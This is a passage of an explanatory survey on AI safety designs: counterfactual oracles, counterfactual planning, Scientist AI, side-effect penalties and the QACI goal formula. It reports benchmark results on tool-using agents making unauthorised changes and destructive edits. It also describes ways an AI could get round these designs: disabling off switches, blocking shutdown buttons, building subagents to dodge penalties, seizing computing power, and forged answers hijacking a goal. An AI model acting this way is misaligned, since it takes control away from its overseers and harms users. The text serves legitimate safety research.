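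Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking another oracle the same question after an erasure. Hiding all the answers at once would help, if this covered every AI people might consult. A later AI could also undo an erasure by reading the hidden answer in the scorer's records and repeating it to people before the week ended. The hidden answer could then affect the outcome, so the earlier AI would again have a reason to choose it for its effects.

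Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the AI to a short list of answers that they consider safe, such as yes and no. A "yes" is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release an AI, but it could still start a bank run, so the design suits questions whose best answer stays the same once people have heard it. Its advantage is that people can act on an answer before they score it. For example, they could fund both the research project the AI picked and a random one, then reward the AI for how much better its pick turned out. This design can also fail when there are several AIs. If people trust only messages of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer, they might ask two AIs for half each. The AIs could then each supply half of a dangerous message, unless people can check one half before asking for the other.

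### Planning in an edited copy of the world

Each erasure leaves the bank without a forecast that might have been a warning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual oracle as two parallel versions of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds the unread version inside the AI. His agent learns a model of the real world and makes an edited copy of it, called the planning world. It works out which action would score best in the planning world, then performs that action in reality. In his version of the oracle, the people in the planning world always see a blank screen. The AI scores well by predicting what happens when they see nothing, and the real screen shows that prediction. In the bank example, the AI answers 5 per cent, and no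 real forecast has to be erased.

But the AI has no data on how people react to a blank screen, because they never see one. Holtman suggests using data from occasions when people asked a different question, since they would have learned as little about the current question from that answer as from a blank screen. This requires knowing which answers are uninformative. For example, depositors may learn a good deal about their bank from a forecast of house prices.

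Holtman applies the same method to the shutdown problem. In the agent's planning world, pressing the shutdown button does nothing, so the agent has no direct reason to keep people away from it. But it can still have an indirect reason. An agent that makes paperclips might calculate that it could threaten the people in its planning world into working for it. If it also calculated that the threat would work better with their access to the button blocked, it would block access to the real button.

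For this, designers only need to extract predicted sensor readings from the model, such as the bank's total withdrawals, and define the score in terms of them. The rest of the model can be almost a black box. However, an agent with physical tools can raise its score by tampering with the sensor. If people could read more of the model, they could make more edits, such as giving the people in the planning world powerful weapons so that the agent would be less willing to start a fight.

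Holtman reports no new experiments but refers to toy simulations in his earlier work, in which people could use a terminal to update the goal of an agent with an equivalent design. In some runs, the people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal did not work, which had counterintuitive effects on the agent's actions in the real world.

### Predicting effects without preferring any

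*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to predict the effects of its answers but have no preference among them. It consists of a world model, which forms theories to explain the evidence, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), it could also act as a guardrail for another AI by predicting the effects of that AI's proposed actions.

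The 2025 proposal acknowledged that even an AI that only tries to be correct can in effect choose between self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take that choice away from the part of the system that learns. This part, the Predictor, estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language, and it treats the publication of a forecast as an intervention. A published forecast q is consistent if

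q = Q(run | do(published forecast = q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. In the first bank example, both 5 and 99 per cent are consistent. Separate software called the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. It would publish 5 per cent.

Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose the central bank steps in only if a published forecast puts the risk at 50 per cent or more, and that stepping in cuts the risk from 60 per cent to 5 per cent. The scaffold could then publish the forecast closest to being consistent, just under 50 per cent, and the central bank would do nothing. A counterfactual oracle would answer 60 per cent, which would turn out to be wrong because the central bank would step in. Holtman notes that people who ask about risks usually want predictions of this kind, which help prevent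 what they predict.

Before the scaffold publishes an answer, a guardrail checks whether publishing it would make a specified harm more likely than staying silent would. It measures the risk in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. For the weaker bank, where the risk is 60 per cent without a panic and 99 per cent with one, the only consistent forecast is 99 per cent. Publishing it would raise the log-odds by about 4.2, so any lower limit would block it. Small increases can still add up. If a hundred answers each added 0.09 to the log-odds, a risk of 0.01 per cent would grow to about 45 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say each deployment needs its own argument that the total stays low.

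Two features of training are meant to keep the Predictor from developing goals of its own. The first, contextualisation, separates facts from claims. If a bank's press release says that deposits are safe, the training data records only that the bank said so. Whether the deposits are safe is a latent variable that the Predictor has to estimate. This should teach it to explain what people say instead of imitating them and their motives. The second, consequence invariance, means that training never rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after people read its answers.

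Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. The probability is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of untrained Predictors that do equally well on the training objective, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten million. The proof is simple algebra, but the bound is useful only if both numbers are small. There are only informal arguments that they are, and nobody can calculate either number directly.

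The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It cites a 2022 method by Tristan Deleu and colleagues, which infers causal structure from data, as an early implementation of this kind of training. LawZero's research page lists an experiment on whether language models notice disturbances to their internal activity, but the experiment used ordinary models. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. In September, *AI Safety* (2026) still described Scientist AI as a set of design requirements, and in November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers were still building it.

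### Where the four problems enter

All three designs use a counterfactual in which the AI is silent: the erasure E, the blank screen in the planning world, or the scaffold's option of making no prediction. Suppose the AI has published a forecast every Monday for years. A missing forecast would alarm depositors and raise the risk of a bank run to 30 per cent. If the AI had never published any forecasts, the risk would be 5 per cent. A counterfactual oracle that learns from real erasures answers 30 per cent. Holtman's oracle could give either answer, depending on how much history the designers edit. The guardrail in Scientist AI would allow a forecast that raised the risk to 30 per cent, because staying silent this Monday would do the same. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

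An erasure requires that no agent reads the answer, so the designers must be able to tell what counts as an agent. If they count only people, they may let a trading program see the hidden forecasts and sell the bank's shares. Holtman acknowledges that his other designs don't solve the problem of subagents that keep running after a shutdown. In Scientist AI's training data, the output of a computation counts as fact, while a statement by an agent counts as a claim. A report by another AI could count as either. The Predictor will accept a report that a bank's reserves are sound if it counts as fact, but may doubt it if it counts as a claim.

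Ontology identification matters least for the counterfactual oracle, because its designers can define F in measurable terms, such as customers withdrawing more than a tenth of deposits in a week. Scientist AI depends on it heavily, because its guardrail needs a variable for harm. A variable labelled "customers suffer serious harm" might instead track whether anyone will report harm. Bengio and colleagues assume, subject to testing, that the Predictor will learn what such statements mean. They argue that a wrong meaning would fit poorly with all the paraphrases, translations and measurements in the data. That argument is plausible where reports and measurements have disagreed, but much less so where reports are the only evidence. They also concede that the Predictor may hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which a later section discusses.

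The counterfactual oracle requires E to be independent of everything else that affects F. Independence also matters to Scientist AI's argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot's guardrail that would have to misjudge 100 risky messages for each of 100 users before a certain severe harm occurred. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But if a single misunderstanding of "harm" causes all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be as high as one in a hundred.

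## Penalising side effects

An oracle can reason as if nobody will read its answer, but an AI that stocks shelves or drives a van has to change the world to do its job. Its designers want the changes the job requires and few others, and they cannot list every other change in advance. An impact penalty charges the AI for change in general. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the AI's score at each step is

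r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world and s′ is the state of a comparison world, called the baseline. The function d measures how much the two states differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised.

The penalty separates intended changes from side effects. An AI making an omelette will still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but an AI crossing a room will walk around a vase, because knocking it over would save only a moment.

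The penalty needs a comparison world because many changes have nothing to do with the AI. If the penalty counted every change since this morning, it would include the movement of clock hands and other people eating lunch.

### Two measures of change

A simple choice of d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But an AI that has done one irreversible thing then pays the maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead look at how many states have become harder to reach. In a world without chance, the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the shortest route and γ is 1 or slightly less. If there is no route, it is 0. Relative reachability is the average loss over the set S of all states:

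d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose a room has two vases, each whole or broken, and five squares where the AI can stand. That makes 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 states. If γ is 1 and both vases are whole in the baseline, the AI could reach all 20 from there. Once it breaks a vase, it can never reach the 10 states in which that vase is whole, so d is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach 15 of the states, so d is 0.75.

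Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, looks at what the AI could still achieve. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Q_i(a) is the highest total score the AI could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing,

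penalty(a) = Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)|

The AI's score is its task reward minus λ times this penalty divided by the sum of the Q_i(∅). The division is there so that the units of the goals don't matter. For example, suppose there are three auxiliary goals and the AI could get 10 points on each after doing nothing. An action that changes these figures to 10, 4 and 13 has a penalty of 0 + 6 + 3 = 9, which is 0.3 after dividing by 30. If this action earns 1 point for the task, its score is about 0.8 with λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments.

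The rise from 10 to 13 counts against the AI because a penalty on decreases alone would let it disable its off switch without penalty. Disabling the switch makes an AI better able to pursue nearly any goal, so it would register as an increase.

Random goals can help because many goals need the same things. In a factory, for example, broken equipment gets in the way of most projects. An AI that stays able to pursue random goals may therefore also stay able to pursue the right one, which its designers failed to write down.

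### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues tested the choice of baseline in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves from square to square. In one, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and its designers want it to leave the vase alone after that.

One possible baseline is the world in which the agent never acted. Suppose that in this world a vase on a conveyor belt breaks after step 4 of a 20-step run. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, but loses 1 point for each step on which the actual world differs from the baseline. An agent that keeps the vase safe loses 16 points and ends with 34. An agent that collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks two steps late, ends with 48. Agents using relative reachability learned to put the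 vase back when the discount factor γ was 0.99. They did not when γ was 1, because a whole vase can still be broken later, so saving it makes no state unreachable.

Using the starting state as the baseline removes this incentive, since the vase was whole at the start. But it gives the agent a reason to interfere in another gridworld, where the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't return to the starting state, so agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt on the way to their own goal. The never-acted baseline gives the agent no reason to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi in that baseline too.

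The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. Taking the vase off the belt might incur a penalty of 10 points. Leaving it off adds no further penalty, but putting it back would add another 10, so the agent ends with 40 points if it leaves the vase off the belt and 30 if it puts it back. Under this baseline, the agent also lets the customer eat. The pharmacy AI's limit on orders involved the same choice of baseline. Removing one morning's alert corresponds to stepwise inaction, while keeping the AI silent since its installation corresponds to the never-acted baseline.

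Turner and colleagues compared the baselines in five gridworlds. Their agent, which used stepwise inaction and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, avoided the side effect in all five. When they changed only the baseline, to the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person and disabled its off switch. With the never-acted baseline, it put the vase back. Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good behaviour. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, still uses stepwise inaction.

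The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, has its own weaknesses. If an AI drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the fall is part of the baseline, so the AI is never penalised for breaking it. The usual remedy is to simulate both worlds further ahead, with the AI doing nothing more in either. Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) shows that this is not enough. Suppose a self-driving car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. It is penalised immediately for the predicted collision, whether or not it later brakes. Once it is moving, doing nothing means running the light, so braking doesn't reduce the penalty. A baseline in which the AI never acted does give the car a reason to brake, because undoing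 its earlier action brings the world closer to that baseline, but the same incentive leads an AI that has rescued a vase to put it back in danger.

A designer could use the never-acted baseline and reward the AI only while the vase stays safe, so that putting it back would forfeit the reward. The designer would then have to decide which effects belong to the task. Doing nothing is also sometimes a bad baseline. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so an AI driver compared against that outcome can spill coffee all over the seats without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default, but acknowledge that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general.

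### Whose effects count

Turner calls an AI clingy if it stops other people from having effects as well as limiting its own. The agent that takes away the sushi is clingy because of its starting-state baseline, but the never-acted baseline can also cause clinginess when people react to what the AI does. Suppose an AI moves a vase and a person then decides to break it. If nobody would have broken the vase if the AI had never acted, the AI incurs a penalty for the breakage, which gives it a reason to keep people away from vases.

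Turner tried to penalise the AI only for effects it is responsible for. He first compared the actual outcome with an imagined world in which the AI does nothing but the person acts as if the AI had moved the vase. The person's decision occurs in both worlds, so the AI isn't penalised for it. But if the person can reach the vase only because the AI moved it, the vase survives in the imagined world and the AI is still penalised. His final version makes a comparison at every step of the AI's plan and penalises only effects that also occur in the actual outcome. For example, it doesn't penalise the AI for pushing a vase off a table if the AI catches it.

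The method requires the AI to identify every relevant agent and work out what each would do in situations that never happen. Even then, an AI could threaten someone into breaking the vase and avoid the penalty, because the person did it. Turner saw that penalising an AI for everyone's actions gives it a reason to restrict people, but penalising it only for its own gives it a reason to make others act for it. He could not find a rule free of value judgements that distinguishes a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who chooses to.

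Attainable utility preservation also requires a definition of what counts as part of the AI. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong showed that a robot can escape the penalty by building a second robot. The penalty measures only what the first robot could achieve, and the first robot can program the second so that building it leaves those abilities unchanged. With the stepwise baseline, the first robot can then do nothing forever without penalty while the second does the task. Simulating further ahead forces the second robot to preserve the first one's abilities but doesn't otherwise constrain it.

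Armstrong considered adding the second robot's abilities to the penalty. The designers would then need a reliable test for what counts as a subagent, and the definitions of an agent covered in a later section do not yet provide one. The first robot might instead set a boulder rolling towards the button it wants pressed, and it makes little sense to measure a boulder's abilities, because a boulder cannot choose what to do.

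### Which changes the penalty counts

Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so the penalty depends on how the world model divides the world into states. Suppose the pharmacy AI can finish a task only by letting three vials of insulin spoil or deleting a patient's record. If one yes-or-no variable represents the three vials and another represents the record, each choice puts half the states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. If each vial has its own variable, there are 16 states. Letting the vials spoil then puts 14 states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875, while the penalty for deleting the record is still 0.5, so the AI deletes the record. If the model instead has one variable for the vials and three for separate entries in the record, the AI lets the insulin spoil.

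Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In the discussion under Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued that a penalty needs human concepts to distinguish a pedestrian's death from a harmless effect such as a pigeon taking flight. Krakovna replied that hitting the pedestrian removes more options, so the measure already penalises it more. Holtman asked whether counting options could also reproduce people's views about running over cats versus pigeons. Turner agreed that such comparisons depend on human values, but he thought a penalty might not need those values to prevent an AI from seizing power. Krakovna expected that an AI could learn much of the necessary structure by observing the world.

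With attainable utility preservation, the designers choose goals instead of weighting states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the effect of this choice in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a game that *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presents as a way to measure progress on side effects. In the game, coloured cells live, die and spread by fixed rules, and there are billions of possible states. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns did not affect its reward, so the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them.

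The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, taken from a neural network that had learned to compress the agent's view into one number. On the easiest building task, the agent avoided 72 per cent of the side effects caused by an agent trained without a penalty. It avoided 37 per cent on a building task with more green cells. On a task where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, it avoided 61 per cent and earned 11 per cent more reward than the unpenalised agent. On a task that involved removing red cells, it avoided only a quarter. When the researchers replaced the network with a random formula, the agent avoided 48 per cent of the side effects on the task with yellow cells, but none on the removal task.

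A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation in two of the three tasks where little changed without the agent acting. But when yellow cells kept appearing, the agent trained with the cruder penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. Setting the weight on attainable utility preservation too high made the agent trained with that method stop moving.

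### Side effects of language-model agents

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a survey by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), traced the main unsolved problems to basic design decisions about the penalty. Recent tests of language models that use tools mostly avoid those decisions by listing what a model may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made a change outside the permitted list in 15.2 per cent of runs, with rates from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Ambiguous requests led to the most errors. For example, when two emails matched a request to forward Alice's email, models often picked one instead of asking. They made such mistakes in 38.8 per cent of ambiguous tasks, despite instructions to ask.

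The researchers wrote the permitted lists by hand, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, a model breaks the rules if it answers a customer's email about an outage and also comments on the linked internal ticket, though some managers would welcome the comment. The overall rate falls to 7.6 per cent when only changes visible to people outside the organisation are counted. Telling models to get confirmation first reduced violations by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

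Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Anthropic's Claude Code never exceeded its permissions when the prompt spelled them out, but exceeded them in 17.1 per cent of cases when they removed that statement from the same tasks. *SNARE* (2026), which generates harmless-looking tasks designed to provoke such behaviour, reports unauthorised actions in about one task in five.

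An agent can complete its task and still cause damage. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), who built the test set *VeriHarm-Bench*, give an example in which a user asks an agent to append one file to another so that running the script again will not duplicate the text. The agent does this by emptying the second file. Leading models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95 per cent of the 150 tasks, but only 37 per cent without causing the harm being tested for. These figures overstate how often ordinary work goes wrong, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which weaker agents had already done harm. They do show that the stronger models still make many of the same mistakes.

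Most such tests count what an agent writes and ignore what it reads. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) describes situations in which just looking at something permanently removes an option the agent needs, so even a complete list of forbidden changes can omit a harmful action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) returns to a general penalty, but replaces auxiliary goals with scores from other models and replaces doing nothing with a cautious default action.

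### The undefined terms

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both face the problem of counterfactuals, because the first compares the current state with a baseline state, s′, and the second compares an action with doing nothing, ∅. The gridworld experiments in effect tested how much the agent's behaviour depends on the baseline, since changing only the baseline changed whether the agent put the vase back or took the customer's dinner.

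Q_i raises the problem of agent detection because it measures what "the AI" could achieve, which requires deciding whether the AI's subagents count. Turner's account of responsibility raises the same problem because it has to separate the AI's effects from other agents' decisions. Choosing S, the set of states over which relative reachability averages, raises the problem of ontology identification, as does choosing the auxiliary goals. A hand-written list of permitted changes also raises this problem, because someone has to decide which changes to record.

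It matters whether the auxiliary goals are independent of one another because the method sums over them. Five near-copies of one goal count five times, which can change the action the AI chooses. The goals must also be related to what people care about, because the method protects the right goal only if the AI's ability to pursue it rises and falls with its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues suspect that this holds for many goals, and their experiments on small boards support it. But Turner also gives a counterexample in which an AI's actions break a vase on the other side of the planet, which may not change its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals at all.

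## A goal defined by questions put to a person in the past

An impact penalty limits what an AI changes, but designers still have to give the AI something to do. If they cannot write down a goal, they could describe a process that would eventually produce one and tell the AI to pursue that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first exact version that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control AI. In his version, a simulated person with an enormous computer and as much time as they needed would produce the goal. The AI would not have to run the simulation, only reason about what it would probably produce. Christiano later worried, among other things, that a person in such unfamiliar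 circumstances might reach bad conclusions.

Question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI, use a real person at a real time instead. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson developed the proposal at Orthogonal, a research organisation that Leake founded and introduced in the post *Orthogonal*. Before launching the AI, its designers generate a long random file and store it on someone's computer. This file is the "question", and the person has about a week to read it and write a reply. The random file contains no real question, but the AI's goal depends on what the person would have written if it had contained one, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions.

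An AI that could ask someone for a goal today would have a reason to pressure them into giving it an easy one. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake explains that the week in which the person answers questions ends before the AI starts, so the AI cannot influence them.

### Finding a file in a universe

Leake and Persson want the goal to be a formula. A formula cannot refer to "the laptop on the desk", so it has to pick out the file from among all the universes a computer could simulate.

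A world-state is a complete description of a universe at one moment. In their sketch, the starting state α is a tape of 0s and 1s for an idealised quantum computer, and the tape also encodes the laws of physics. If the tape reads as the binary number N, the universe gets a weight proportional to 1/(N + 1)². A tape that encodes 5 gets 1/36 and one that encodes 999 gets one millionth, so universes with short descriptions get most of the weight. A moment's weight also falls with the square of the number of steps since the start. Leake chose the square because an exponential decline would leave a universe as old as ours with almost no weight.

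The method for finding the file is called blob location, and it uses two programs. One program, f, splits a world-state ω into the text b and everything else, τ. The other, g, builds a world-state from τ and any text b′ of the same length:

f(ω) = (b, τ)

g(b′, τ) = the world-state with b′ in place of b

The two programs must agree for every possible text, so that f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ). The designers don't need to know how a hard drive stores a bit in terms of particles, because the formula adds up every pair of programs that passes this check. Each pair contributes

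K(f, g) × F(ω) × average over b′ of [P(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (running time of g and f)]

K measures simplicity. Under the definition that Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit in the description of the programs divides K by 4. F(ω) is the weight of ω within the period that the search covers. For each pair, only the matches with the highest weight count, and these are meant to be the closest in time. P measures how much of their past two world-states share:

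P(ω, ω′) = Σ F(α, ω₀) × F(ω₀, ω) × F(ω₀, ω′)

Here F(x, y) is how strongly y belongs to the future of x, and the sum covers every possible earlier state ω₀. An edited world gets more weight if it could easily have developed from the same past as the real one.

The full goal uses blob location four times. The designers save one large file of observations before generating the question, and a second after the question but before launching the AI. Leake and Persson expect the first to include the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia. The formula locates both files and the question, keeping only combinations in which the question comes before the second file. It then inserts a new question q′ and searches the future of the edited world for an answer π.

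A search for whatever text is easiest to find would return rubbish, such as a row of zeros. The formula therefore looks for a signed answer, in which the symbol ∥ joins two texts:

Sign(π, q′) = Hash(π ∥ q′) ∥ π

The hash is a scrambled string of 2³¹ bits, or about 268 megabytes, calculated from the answer and the question. People in the edited world must be able to calculate it, but doing so must require more computing power than f, g and the AI have. For example, it might need a quantum computer when the AI has only ordinary ones. The search then has to find a signed answer that someone stored, because it cannot make one up.

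Finally, the formula reads the answer as mathematics. An answer of "1+2" would evaluate to 3, while "hello" evaluates to nothing and drops out. A valid answer yields a function u that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the AI's goal is a weighted average of these functions,

Score(a) = Σ w × u(a)

where the sum covers every combination of universe, location and answer, and w is its weight. The weights of the answers to any one located question add up to 1, so a hard-to-find answer does not count against the location. The AI returns a single action, which could be a Linux command. Leake expects that a capable AI would use it to build and launch a better AI.

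A week is too short to work out how to score every action. But the person's answer can contain further questions to themselves, each of which restarts the week with notes from the last attempt. The person could use this to think for the equivalent of centuries, or to put one question to many copies of themselves in case some fail to reply.

### Replacing four bits

Suppose a woman tosses a coin four times and types the result, 1011, into her laptop as the question. The laptop stores a checksum, which is 1 if the text has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, and a server keeps a backup. The new question is 0110, whose correct checksum is 0. The program g could insert the new question in at least four ways.

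| What g changes | File | Checksum | Backup | Her memory | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file | 0110 | 1 | 1011 | 1011 | None, because the laptop reports a damaged file |
| The file and checksum | 0110 | 0 | 1011 | 1011 | A reply to 1011, because the server restores its backup |
| The file, checksum and backup | 0110 | 0 | 0110 | 1011 | A warning that someone has tampered with her laptop |
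| All of these and her memory | 0110 | 0 | 0110 | 0110 | A reply to 0110 |

All four pass the check because in each case f can recover the new text and the same τ. They differ in what τ contains. When g changes only the file, τ includes the old checksum, the old backup and her memory of typing 1011. The table could have more rows, since the last coin is still on her desk.

Different weights are highest for different rows. Changing only the file takes the shortest and fastest programs. Changing everything scores highest on shared past, because other coin tosses would have led to the same edited world, whereas a file that contradicts its backup needs something like a disk fault. Suppose P is 1 for a world that other tosses would have produced and almost 0 for a world that needs a fault. The average of P is then 1 if g changes everything. If g changes only the file, the average is about 1/16,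 because the original text is the only one of the sixteen that needs no fault. A program that changes everything would lose this advantage if it were two bits longer, since each extra bit divides the weight by 4.

A real question has to be more than two billion bits long, to leave room for a signed answer of the same length. On the same assumptions, changing everything would then have an overwhelming advantage if some pair of programs could work out all the consequences of different tosses. This also requires the text to come from chance. An earlier post on blob location, *QACI*, suggested that if the text is quantum-random, inserting another text might just mean finding the branch of the universe where the text was different. If a fixed program had generated the text, there would be no such branch.

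### Why text might be easier to point at

Leake chose text because a long random string can be specified exactly and is very unlikely to turn up elsewhere by accident. Orthogonal's researchers consider text an easier target than diamond or human values, whose definitions might no longer apply if the AI's ontology changed. A program that reads a file still either returns the right bits or doesn't, whatever the file turns out to be made of.

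This argument is strong for finding the text. A program could just contain the text as a constant, but a random text of two billion bits would make the program about two billion bits longer, so the program's weight would be negligible. The designers also don't have to define most human concepts. If the AI needs to know whether a heavily sedated patient is well, the person can consider the case and apply their own understanding of "well".

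The argument is weaker for replacing the text. All four edits in the table start from the same original text, but they differ in the world in which the woman reads the new one. Designers have to decide what else changes when the text does, whereas for diamonds they have to decide which objects count. An exact copy of the original bits doesn't help them decide what else changes.

Text is also much easier to copy than a diamond. A long, random file is unlikely to have an accidental match, but someone who has seen it can still copy it.

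### Forged questions and answers

Some false locations are accidents, in which the programs find the wrong thing and inserting a question produces garbage. Leake hopes the resulting scores will mostly cancel out. An earlier version of the formula appeared in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which warned that the garbage might drown out the real answers.

Forgeries are more dangerous, because they all shift the scores in the same direction. Suppose the person's function scores action A at 0.6 and action B at 0.5, while a forger's function scores A at 0 and B at 1, the maximum. If the forger's answers have a tenth of the weight, A scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and B scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, so the AI chooses B. The forger could be a distant civilisation or an AI launched later, and it could fill a large part of the universe with easily found forgeries.

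The main defence is to count only the closest matches in time, which should favour the person's answer over anything a later AI plants. But the formula applies this rule separately to each pair of programs, so a forger can plant a copy that a different, simpler pair finds easily. Suppose the forged answer appears ten times as many steps after the question as the real one, but the programs that find it are ten bits shorter. The delay divides its weight by about 100, while the shorter programs multiply it by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Other things equal, the forgery has about 10,000 times the weight of the real answer.

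A simulation could have the same effect without containing any false text. Christiano had already warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) that definitions based on simplicity can go wrong when another agent simulates the person they are meant to describe. If the simpler programs find the file in the simulation, the simulation's owner controls which answer counts.

Leake's other defences are less developed. One replaces the average with Rose bargaining, a rule for combining scoring functions that is meant to resist threats. In another, Leake hopes that the person, during the repeated weeks, works out a decision theory that makes threats and forgeries unprofitable. *An argument against indirect normativity* described a related, older objection to Christiano's proposal, withholding the details but reporting that Christiano agreed it was serious. A reply to the post warned that blackmail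 could let a distant attacker take over an AI, and said that nobody yet knew how to describe a situation in which blackmail never pays.

Leake lists several other problems as open. In a quantum universe with many branches, a civilisation could generate random files until some branch contained the right one, so it might not need to see the original. Leake asked for someone who knows more physics to check this. Someone in the edited world might also launch a dangerous AI during the week itself, when the rule about closeness in time offers little protection.

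### Estimating a goal that nobody can compute

Nobody has computed this goal. *A rough sketch* calls its earlier version "highly uncomputable", and the later one still adds up all the universes that a quantum computer could simulate. The AI would have to estimate the answer, and *A rough sketch* suggests using something like logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Leake points out that people make comparable guesses when they know a colleague well, and can often tell what the colleague is thinking without simulating the universe from its beginning.

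So an AI could plausibly make some useful estimates, but guessing about the colleague requires knowing which colleague is meant. For QACI, the AI must also estimate how much weight goes to forgeries in universes it has never observed, and it has no one to ask about them.

A reader commenting on Leake's dialogue objects that the AI may need to be far more intelligent than people before the method works at all, whereas a safer design would start to work at lower levels of ability. Orthogonal answers that the goal scores actions instead of whole worlds, so a weaker AI could return something modest, such as advice that people can read and check. This helps with the AI's output, but the weaker AI still has to estimate the same formula.

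The proposal also assumes an AI that cares only about finding a high-scoring action. Leake acknowledges that such an AI might try to seize more computing power to improve its estimate, so the designers would have to confine it until it returned its one action. Building an AI that reliably pursues a given formula is a separate problem, and Leake advised people with ideas about it not to publish them.

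Blob location would be easier to study by itself, and *QACI* suggested that some experiments might be possible. No results seem to have appeared by December 2026, and it is unclear whether Orthogonal is still working on the proposal.

### Where the formula leaves a choice open

The problem of counterfactuals arises in g and P, which determine what the world is like after the new question goes in. "If the question had been different" could reasonably mean that only the file changes or that everything does. These two readings lead to different answers, and so to different scores for the AI's actions. If the person also reasons about what the AI's fixed code will do with the answer, the problem of logical counterfactuals arises too.

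No symbol in the formula stands for the person. The last search accepts any text with the right signature, so the problem of detecting agents arises at Sign(π, q′). If a chatbot on the woman's laptop writes the reply and a script signs it, the reply counts as hers. Whether it should depends on whether the chatbot was her tool or another agent with its own aims. One of Leake's suggested improvements would replace the hash with a requirement that the searching programs be agents trying to find the text in the intended way. The formula would then directly include the concept of an agent, which is undefined. The proposal that inspired QACI looks for the user as an agent from the start.

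Ontology identification is a problem for both f, which has to find the file in whatever variables a universe's physics uses, and K, which determines which ways of finding it are simple. Simplicity depends on the programming language, and *a rough sketch* warns that such details could dominate the result. In the four-bit example, a language that made one pair of programs three bits longer could change which edit had the most weight.

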